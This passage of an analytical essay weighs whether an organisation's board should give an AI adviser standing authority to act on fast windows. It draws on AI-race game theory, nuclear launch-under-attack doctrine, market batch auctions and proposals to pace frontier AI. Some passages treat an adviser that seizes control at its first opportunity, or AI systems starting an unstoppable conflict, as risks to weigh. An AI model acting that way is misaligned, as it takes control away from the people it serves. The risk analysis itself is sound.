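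Suppose delegating would keep the board's organisation level with a rival that triples every year, but the board would have only a 70 per cent chance of keeping control of its own system. On average, the board would then control 70 per cent of a half share, or 35 per cent. If it held back and doubled every year, it would have 40 per cent after one year and 31 per cent after two. In this example, delegating is worse over one year and better over two. The calculation treats a system out of control as worth nothing to the board, which favours delegating, because such a system might also attack the board.

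### Rivals that delegate because others might

Supporters usually assume that some rival will delegate, but some of the organisations already doing so would apparently prefer a slower race. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company's figures for AI-led research and oversight would change if developers coordinated their pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown, according to Kahn, while OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

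If each side delegates mainly because it fears that the other will, the concession argument is partly self-fulfilling. The board gives its adviser standing authority in case the rival has done the same. The rival notices that the board now bids within seconds and gives its own system the same authority. Each then believes it was right about the other. Restraint is much harder to notice, because a rival that let an opening pass looks just like one that never saw it, so each side will tend to overestimate how much the other has delegated.

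But knowing that the fear is mutual does not remove it. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would change who leads the race and accomplish little else. Developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. An agreement to slow down would therefore need reliable verification.

This argument is a serious objection to one organisation halting AI development on its own, but it applies only partly to letting fast windows pass. An organisation that lets them pass still builds and uses AI, and could stay in the lead if most of its progress came from slower work.

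The board's restraint may also influence a rival that delegates out of fear, if the rival can see it. It will not affect a rival that wants speed or expansion for its own sake, like Carlsmith's locusts. The board can look for clues about which kind of rival it faces in how the rival acts where it has no competitor. A rival that delegates only out of fear has no reason to hurry there and can leave the decision to its people.

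## Comparing the two costs

By now the board has a rough idea of what it loses if it misses the 02:00 opening, and of what it risks if the adviser acts alone. To choose, it has to put both on one scale. The test below is a home-made illustration of how to do that and does not come from the literature. The board should forgo an opening when

p × s × L < q × V + e.

The left side is the expected loss that delegating prevents, where p is the chance that the window is real, s is the chance that the board's delegate reaches it first, and L is the loss if the board misses it. The right side is the expected cost of delegating, where q is the chance that the board permanently loses control, V is the value of that control, and e is the expected cost of ordinary errors.

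Suppose control is worth 100 and missing the window costs 20. The window has an even chance of being real, delegating carries a 2 per cent risk of losing control, and errors cost 0.5 on average. Delegating then has an expected cost of 2.5, so it is better only if the adviser has more than a 25 per cent chance of beating the other bidders. If the chance is 30 per cent, delegating prevents an expected loss of 3 and is slightly better. If it is 20 per cent, delegating prevents an expected loss of only 2, and the board should forgo the window.

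### How the number of delegating rivals matters

When several equally fast systems go for the same block, each has an equal chance of getting it, so the adviser's chance is a half against one rival, a quarter against three and a fifth against four. With the figures above, forgoing the block becomes the better choice when there is a fourth rival. A head start can offset this. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an AI company a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the commercial prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time without the lead.

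Rivals also affect L. If nobody else delegates, a missed block may go to no one, and the board loses only the extra price of a replacement, say 4. The adviser is then sure to win, but it prevents an expected loss of only 2, so the board should let the window pass. One delegating rival raises L to 20 and lowers s to a half, so the adviser now prevents an expected loss of 5. Further rivals mostly lower s, though they also make it more likely that at least one of them will act recklessly and win, as *To regulate or not* (2019) found for larger groups of AI developers. On these figures, the case for delegating is strongest when there are one or two serious rivals.

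### Three kinds of window

The answer also depends on the kind of window. In every row of this table, V is 100 and s is 0.3.

| Window | p | L | q | e | Loss prevented | Cost of delegating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open-ended authority | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2.01 | Forgo |
| Small, tightly limited authority | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Delegate |
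| Decisive, adviser's word only | 0.16 | 80 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.8 | 6 | Forgo |
| Decisive, independently confirmed | 0.78 | 80 | 0.05 | 1 | 18.7 | 6 | Delegate |
| Compounding, over three years | 0.5 | 8 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | Forgo |
| Compounding, over five years | 0.5 | 18 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 | Delegate |

Small windows recur, so the board has to judge the whole series. Fifty of them would together save it 1.5. If each use of the authority carries an independent 2 per cent risk of losing control, the chance of losing it at some point is

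1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, or about 64 per cent.

The risks may not be independent. If the 2 per cent is the chance that the adviser is the kind of system that would seize control at the first opportunity, fifty uses still carry a total risk of about 2 per cent, because the adviser either is such a system or is not. Even at that risk, the expected loss exceeds the value of the windows. Delegating is worthwhile only if a spending limit and a right to return the capacity reduce q, the risk per use, to at most about one in 5,000.

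For a decisive window, the table uses the earlier false-alarm figures, in which 16 per cent of reports are true on the adviser's word alone and 78 per cent are true with a second, independent source. Adding the second source reverses the answer, and the board should then refuse only if it puts the risk to control above about 18 per cent. This is the strongest case for delegating, and it gets stronger as L approaches V. If missing the window would be as bad as losing control, V drops out and the board only has to compare p × s with q (leaving errors aside).

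The third kind of loss compounds. In the table, the loss from missing the window is 2 in the first year and grows by 30 per cent each year. The total is 8 after three years and 18 after five, and waiting stops being the better choice between the fourth year and the fifth. The board's decision therefore depends on how soon it could stop the gap from widening. If it expects to have a safe way to delegate within three years, it can wait.

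### The rival's choice

The comparison so far holds the rival's behaviour fixed, but the rival faces the same decision. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either keeps a normal pace or speeds up by spending less on reducing risk.

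Their arithmetic also applies to the choice between forgoing a window and delegating to AI. Suppose one of two organisations will win a prize worth 20. If both follow the same policy, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one delegates, it wins nine times in ten. If either delegates, both suffer a loss c, perhaps because the AI systems start a conflict that nobody can stop. The board's expected payoff comes first in each cell.

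| | Rival forgoes | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Board forgoes** | 10, 10 | 2 − c, 18 − c |
| **Board delegates** | 18 − c, 2 − c | 10 − c, 10 − c |

If the rival delegates, the board does better to delegate too, because it gets 10 − c instead of 2 − c. If the rival forgoes, the board gets 18 − c by delegating and 10 by forgoing, so delegating is better only if c is below 8.

When c is 5, delegating is dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both sides therefore delegate and get 5 each, although they would each have got 10 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 10, a side that breaks mutual restraint gets 8 instead of 10, so restraint is stable. Mutual delegation is also stable, but it gives each side 0. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who settle for rabbits if they doubt one another.

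In general, delegating is dominant when

(½ − x)(A − B) > c,

where A is the winner's payoff, B is the loser's, and x is the chance that a side that forgoes alone still wins.

Researchers disagree about which game-theory model describes competition over AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures each side's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A side that pauses alone always lowers its own security by this measure, so racing is the dominant strategy, but the formula leaves out catastrophes that would hit both sides. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a technology powerful enough to justify a race would also make the race extremely dangerous, so the real obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

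The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates the chance of catastrophe above which mutual restraint becomes stable. This threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose does not affect the threshold, because a side considering breaking a mutual pause is not about to lose.

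The table also shows a problem with the break-even test. When the rival delegates, the board loses c whatever it does, so c cannot affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about the race to build human-level AI, where a catastrophe that everyone shares cancels out of the decision to move first. The board should therefore count in q only the risk that its own delegation adds. This weakens the case for restraint where the danger is a general disaster that the rival may cause anyway. It hardly weakens the case where the danger is that the board loses control of its own adviser, because the rival's choice does not create that risk.

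Restraint is easier to sustain when the two sides meet repeatedly. In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let each side punish a breach by accelerating in every later round. The threat can work if mutual restraint pays better in each round than mutual acceleration, and if the decisive event is unlikely to come soon. It therefore suits small, recurring windows better than a decisive one, which may leave no later round for punishment.

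People may not compare the two costs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe kind. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had. Despite the title, the evidence on falling behind is weaker, since the effect of race position was not significant in one of the two fullest analyses. These were exploratory findings from a game, but they suggest that a board could copy its rival without weighing the risk.

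### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016, sets out the model that much later work revises. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

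Each team may know no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. The formulas in the report give the following chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 2 and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

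Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting corners will help them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it lowers the risk if capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

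The usual result seems to contradict the break-even test, in which having many delegating rivals is a reason to forgo. They differ because a team in the race model suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equal teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so the expected harm to a team from its own carelessness falls as the field grows. In the break-even test, the board risks losing control as soon as it grants the authority, whether or not the adviser wins the block. If the danger came only from winning the block, s would appear on both sides of the test, and the number of rivals would matter much less. The board therefore needs to know whether it fears the adviser's access to its money and systems, or only the purchase itself.

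### Later race models

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which reduces the gain from cutting corners and usually makes the race safer. Public knowledge of capabilities remains more dangerous than private knowledge when small leads nearly always decide a race between hostile states, but it is safer when luck plays a larger part, because states that find themselves far apart compete less.

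Two papers from 2026, in which firms can respond to each other over time instead of choosing once, give another reason to favour openness. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, one can safely stop first. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, and if they trust each other too little, they always do.

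In the second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research catches up. The paper finds that when the danger is low, firms only race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder, since a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. Knowing a rival's strength can therefore tempt a team to cut corners in a single contest, but it lets firms reward restraint in a long one. The board's position is closer to the long contest, as long as the two organisations keep competing in the same market.

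The original model also scores a safe victory as 1 and a disaster as 0, so a disaster can never be worse than a victory is good. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this limit and has two states choose between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing. If the states are equally capable, the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable when catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races. When one state is well ahead, there may be a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, so a leader cannot assume that its reasons for restraint will persuade a weaker rival.

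Newer work mostly supports the old result about the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. In Gan's main illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four, compared with 6 per cent if a common rule sets everyone's pace. One company's restraint achieves much less than such a rule. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts.

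### Where the test fails

The break-even test needs probabilities that nobody knows. To justify their 15 per cent, Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5 per cent for human extinction and an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. With V at 100, the right side of the test would range from about 5 to 31 on those figures. They also concern AI far more capable than any human, so they are weak evidence about an adviser that buys computing capacity. The value of q can also change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, so an organisation that delegates to keep up may raise q.

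The values are hard to compare as well. Readers of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputed its assumption that catastrophe is much worse than winning is good. One pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let a particular leader live almost for ever instead of dying of old age, so that leader might accept a risk that most people would refuse. A board could treat its control as infinitely valuable, but then even the smallest risk of losing it would rule out every use of an AI system. A board that already uses one evidently does not value control that highly.

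The most practical difficulty is that the test multiplies p, s and L, which all come largely from the adviser. If each is 20 per cent too high, their product is 73 per cent too high. In the opening example with s at 0.2, the expected loss would appear to be 3.5 instead of 2, and the board would delegate when it should let the window pass.

This can happen even when the adviser is honest. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. The Air Force would also operate many of the missiles the United States built in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961, when Americans learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Soviet boasting had encouraged the error, which shows that a rival can distort the estimates too.

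### What a cautious board can conclude from ranges

The board doesn't need exact figures if one side of the test is larger under every plausible assumption. For a small window, it can assume that the window is certainly real and the adviser is certain to win. Delegating then prevents a loss of 0.2. After subtracting 0.01 for errors, the board should still let the window pass unless it is confident that the risk to control is below 0.19 per cent. This conclusion doesn't depend on the adviser's probabilities, but the board does need its own estimate of what a small window is worth.

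The same method is much less conclusive for large windows. In the opening example, suppose p is between 0.3 and 0.7, s between 0.2 and 0.4, and L between 10 and 30. The expected loss from forgoing is then between 0.6 and 8.4. If q is between 1 and 5 per cent and e between 0.2 and 1, the expected loss from delegating is between 1.2 and 6. These ranges overlap, so the test can't show which loss is larger. Option value then favours forgoing, provided the board could recover from missing the window but not from losing control. If it could recover from neither, option value no longer favours forgoing, and both choices are bets.

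Gan estimates how much of the extra danger from racing would vanish if arriving first no longer helped a company win the prize. The answer is 91 per cent if racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and 69 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent chance, which is most of the extra danger in both cases. But when Gan first makes each company bear the full risk that its own research adds, the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the total in the more dangerous case. A result can therefore hold across a wide range of numbers and still depend on how the researcher frames the question.

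The board can also use ranges to see which figures are worth improving. For the decisive window, a second source with its own data raised p almost fivefold, from 0.16 to 0.78. For the small windows, tight limits on the adviser's authority cut q by a factor of 200. Settling whether V is 100 or 120 would change the cost of delegating by a fifth at most.

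## Preparing so that missed windows can be survived

The board can lower L, the loss from missing a window, before any window opens. In the opening example of the break-even test, L was 20, the adviser had a 30 per cent chance of winning the block, and delegating was slightly better. If spare computing capacity cut L to 15, delegating would prevent an expected loss of only 2.25 at a cost of 2.5, so the board should let the window pass.

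Spare capacity also helps when the adviser would have lost the race anyway. Counting those cases, a board that delegates and has no reserve can expect to lose 9.5 per window, compared with 7.5 for a board that has a reserve and lets the window pass. The reserve is therefore worth having if it costs less than 2 per window.

Nuclear planners have worked on a deadlier version of this problem since the 1950s.

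### Launch under attack, minute by minute

The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos, and Russia knows where they are. Launch under attack means firing them after a warning but before the incoming warheads can destroy them. The exact procedure is secret and public accounts differ by a few minutes, but an attack from Russian silos would go roughly like this:

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
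|---|---|
| 0 | The missiles leave their silos. |
| 1 | American satellites detect the heat of their engines. |
| 2 to 5 | Warning officers judge whether the attack is real and call an emergency conference. |
| 5 to 8 | Aides connect the president, and a senior commander describes the attack and the possible responses. |
| 8 to 20 | The president decides. During this time ground radars should confirm or contradict the satellites. |
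| 20 to 22 | The president gives an identifying code, and a command centre sends the order. |
| 22 to 25 | Launch crews check the order and fire. |
| 30 | The first Russian warheads arrive. |

The president has about twelve minutes at best to decide, and any delay in the earlier steps shortens that time. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could reach Washington in less than fifteen minutes and kill the president before he or she decides.

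In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, James Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded North American air defence, describes what the president has to do in this time. The president has to hear about the attacker's likely intentions, the options, the civilian casualties each would cause and the fallout in neighbouring countries. The president may also want to consult advisers, who may be hard to find, and has to consider whether the warning is false, because nobody can call a missile back after launch.

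### Riding out an attack

The alternative is to ride out an attack, which means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards. A country can only seriously consider this if it would still have weapons to retaliate with. The United States has 14 missile submarines, each of which can carry 20 missiles. Eight or more are usually at sea, where they are very hard for an enemy to find. With four warheads on each missile, eight submarines would carry 640 warheads, so the United States could lose every silo and still destroy any country that attacked it.

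A simple comparison shows how this affects the decision. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, G the extra loss from having the silo missiles destroyed, and C the cost of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting is better when

p × G < (1 − p) × C.

If C is ten times G, the president should wait unless the warning is more than 91 per cent likely to be real. Submarines reduce G, because the silo missiles matter less to a country that has other weapons left. If that makes C a hundred times G, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. The submarines make it much less important to act on the warning at once, even though they don't make it more accurate.

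Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research centre. They observe that a country with survivable forces loses less by riding out a large attack, which makes a decision less urgent. They also recommend preparations such as a handbook for nuclear crises, exercises for the president's senior advisers and earlier warning of what an enemy is about to do.

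Some of this preparation makes people faster, which helps when a window lasts hours or days. But even if drills and a handbook halved the time for every step, the six-hour board would still need three hours, too long for a twenty-minute window, so its preparation has to make missing the window bearable.

### Winnefeld's delayed order

Winnefeld thinks a president who has to choose between launching at once and doing nothing could easily choose wrongly. He proposes a third option called "decide under attack". The president would order a response that began only after a few hours, using submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving silo missiles. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the response would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president.

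He considers four cases:

| Case | Launch at once or do nothing | With a delayed order |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack, president ready to respond | The response goes ahead, and nobody can change it. | The response goes ahead, and a surviving president can change it first. |
| Real attack, president unsure | There may be no response. | The response goes ahead hours later, even if the president is dead. |
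| False warning, president ready to respond | The president starts a nuclear war by mistake. | The president cancels the order before anything is fired. |
| False warning, president unsure | It is a close call. | It is a close call, and the president cancels any order already given. |

The proposal resembles the recallable order the chair of the board could give, except that the board's window closes too soon for a full check. Submarines can wait for hours without losing their ability to respond, so the president can take the time to check.

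A delayed order is also riskier than riding out an attack in one respect, because under Winnefeld's proposal the response happens unless somebody stops it, whereas a country that rides out an attack responds only when somebody gives an order. Winnefeld accepts that a false warning could then lead to war if the president gave the order and could not cancel it, because communications had failed or because the president was incapacitated and had no successor at hand. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, which is reasonable if the failures are independent, but a cyberattack could both create a false warning and cut communications.

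The president could still launch at once if certain that the attack was real, and that certainty could be mistaken. In 1979, screens in Colorado falsely showed a massive attack, which might have looked more convincing to a president than the five missiles that Petrov doubted in 1983.

### What waiting would cost

The most obvious objection to waiting is that it would probably mean losing the land-based missiles. Winnefeld still wants to keep them, partly as insurance against a technical fault in the other weapons. Their loss would matter less to a country that only needs to be able to retaliate, since it can rely on submarines. They are more useful if the country also hopes to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles before they fly, because they can be launched within minutes.

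Chambers and colleagues worry about command as well as weapons. Submarines are little use if no one with authority survives to give an order, or if the order cannot reach them. Chambers and colleagues therefore want the United States to make its communications robust enough that no president would feel pressed to launch before losing them. A delayed order partly solves this problem, because the president gives it while the system still works. But the longer the delay, the more likely the president is to lose the ability to change the order.

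The third concern is deterrence. An enemy might be more willing to attack if it expected a slow response, or believed that a shocked government would never respond. Chambers and colleagues therefore reject giving up prompt launch, though they acknowledge that haste increases the risk of miscalculation. Winnefeld argues that his proposal could strengthen deterrence, because an enemy would know that killing the president could not prevent the response.

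Neither side can test its claim about an enemy's reasoning. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 experts, held a workshop and ran two table-top exercises. They describe many of their conclusions as subjective. Their argument is stronger for a country whose weapons or command are vulnerable than for one with several hundred warheads hidden at sea.

If a board announces that it will let fast windows pass, its rival can plan around the policy. A reserve may help the board recover from a missed window, but it doesn't deter the rival the way a nuclear-armed submarine deters an attack.

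### American policy in 2026

The United States has kept the option of launching under attack. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the country does not rely on this option, because its forces can withstand a first attack and still respond.

The Pentagon is revising its guidance on using nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the new version will put more weight on tactical weapons and limited strikes, and possibly less on damage limitation, which means destroying or disabling an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do harm. Putting less weight on damage limitation would remove one reason for haste, since those strikes have to come before the enemy fires. But the greater emphasis on limited strikes may add another, because Chambers and colleagues expect a president to face pressure to respond within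 hours or days if an enemy used a nuclear weapon in a regional war.

The main international commitment on AI is political. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. Russia was not part of either. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, consider China's agreement a valuable first step. They also report that putting AI into nuclear operations is currently a low priority at the Pentagon, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of command systems.

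The agreement does not settle what human control requires. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the principle into operational safeguards. The need is becoming more pressing because the United States is modernising its nuclear command systems. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) explains that early warning already uses semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could change how officials process, verify and present the information.

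Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, warns that AI may speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe to be true (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). He thinks the greatest danger may lie here rather than in giving AI direct authority over weapons. His warning covers conventional military systems too, because they supply much of the information surrounding a nuclear decision. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still depend on an AI system's account of the attack, just as the board depends on its adviser's account of the opening. A few extra hours help only if people use them to consult sources other than that system.

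### Rules that take away the prize for speed

Submarines let a country survive being slow. Markets offer another approach, which is to change the rules so that being slow costs less.

In a frequent batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short fixed period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price, regardless of the order in which they arrived. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed this to replace continuous trading, in which the exchange handles each message as it comes.

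In the earlier example, a share is on offer at £10.01 when news raises its value to £10.05. In a batch auction, the quoting firm can cancel its offer at any time before the period ends, so a buyer's message arriving a few microseconds sooner rarely matters.

Now suppose the firm is so slow that it misses the whole period and still has 1,000 shares on offer at £10.01. Two fast firms want them. Neither can win by being first, so they compete on price, and each bids £10.05 for 1,000 shares. At any lower price, the two firms would want 2,000 shares and only 1,000 would be available, so the auction settles at £10.05. The slow firm receives the full value of its shares without having reacted to the news.

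Speed still helps when news arrives just before a period ends. But if each period lasts a tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only from news in the last 10 microseconds, or one ten-thousandth of the period.

A speed bump is a deliberate delay, and its effect depends on whom it delays. If a buyer's message would arrive 200 microseconds before the quoting firm's cancellation, delaying both by 350 microseconds changes nothing. Delaying only the buyer lets the firm cancel in time. The American exchange IEX sends all incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX adjusts the prices of certain orders without this delay, which protects them from fast traders whose messages are still in the cable.

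Aquilina and colleagues, who studied the London races, estimated that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. This cost is what investors pay to trade immediately, mainly through the gap between buying and selling prices. An investor who pays £300 in such costs on a large order would save about £51. They calculated the figure of 17 per cent from the racers' profits, without an experiment, and assumed that competition would pass the savings on to investors.

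Adoption has been limited. Most large stock exchanges open and close the day with an auction, so the method is familiar, but they trade continuously in between. Taiwan's exchange matched orders every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs short auctions alongside continuous trading. These grew quickly in 2018, but largely because new rules had restricted trading in private venues, so their growth is weak evidence of demand for protection from faster traders. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast data and space near their computers, which gives them a reason to keep traders competing on speed.

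Speed bumps can also harm some traders. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders that traded against existing quotes, but firms that paid for a faster type of order could still cancel their quotes without delay. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that trading became more costly across the Canadian market, because these firms could withdraw their quotes when they saw a large order being filled elsewhere. In 2020 the SEC rejected an American proposal for a one-sided delay.

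A market would have to collect bids for much longer than a tenth of a second to help the six-hour board. If the sale of computing capacity stayed open from 02:00 to 09:00, the board could finish deliberating, send its order at 08:00 and compete on price. However, the block would stand idle for those seven hours, which the sellers would presumably dislike.

Such a rule would also weaken the rival's reason to delegate. In the earlier game, with a prize of 20 and a shared loss of 5, a side that held back alone won only one time in ten, so delegating was always the better choice. If the rule raised that chance to three in ten, delegating against a restrained rival would add 4 to a side's expected winnings but incur the loss of 5, so mutual restraint would become stable.

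### Proposals to pace AI development

An exchange can impose a delay because every order passes through its computers. AI developers have no shared system like this, so rules about their speed depend on agreement or law, and on someone checking that the rules are followed.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most prominent proposal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing improvements in capability enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping training. He proposes three steps:

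1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to support this, because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

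Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would set a speed limit to prevent AI systems from taking over the whole process of building their successors. Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested basing a speed limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, with a lower loss meaning better predictions. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. The idea resembles the board's position in reverse, because developers would wait for people so that people would not have to hurry to keep up with AI.

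Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but warned of drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

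Anthropic fears that a limit on loss would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, and might then advance faster once the limit rose.

Such a limit could miss a lot of progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, although the models improved greatly in other ways. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of that progress. It would have more effect now, because loss has been falling quickly since GPT-5.3.

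Companies could also cheat a limit on pre-training loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high enough to seem safe. They think the limit would be useful but inferior to other proposals.

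One alternative is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Companies would then have a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore prefer a broad definition of such work, even though it sometimes includes harmless work, to a narrow one that companies can evade.

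Verification would require inspectors to test models from different companies on the same text, because models differ in their training data and in how they divide up words, which makes the companies' own figures hard to compare. Inspectors would also need to see how each company divides its computing power and whether it is running any undeclared training. Anthropic proposes that outside evaluators track how much of each company's research AI does, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power.

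An inspector can see the evidence and vouch for a company, but rivals have to trust the inspector, because the details that would convince them might also help them catch up. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, and METR could describe the missing evidence only in general terms.

For now, the main American commitments are voluntary. In late September the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they committed to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the government is considering giving these commitments legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police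 yourselves." *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, and observed that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A rule that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader, which gives rivals grounds for suspicion but doesn't make the rule wrong.

Progress between governments is slower still. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but in October 2026 The Star ran the headline *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*. A hotline could help each side find out whether an alarming event was an accident, but it would not let either verify how fast the other is developing AI.

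An agreement to slow the development of new models could limit how far a winner gets ahead by using each prize to build a better system, so fewer of the board's missed windows would lead to compounding losses. Even if well verified, it would not keep the 02:00 opening from closing at 02:20, because the adviser and its rival already work at machine speed.

### What could serve as a survivable force

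Missile submarines let a country wait because an attack on its silos does not disable the submarines, and those that survive are enough to respond with. An organisation facing rival AI systems also needs assets that would survive an attack and be enough to respond with.

A reserve of money or computing capacity is the simplest preparation, but it can cost more than the losses it prevents. In the earlier example, an organisation with a computing budget of £50 million lost about £73,000 a year by letting every opening pass. Keeping 5 per cent of its capacity in reserve would cost £2.5 million a year, which those losses alone don't justify. If the reserve would also prevent a single loss of £100 million, it is worth having when the chance of that loss is above about 2.4 per cent a year. The organisation can lower the cost by using the spare capacity for work it can interrupt, or by paying a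 supplier for the right to claim capacity in an emergency.

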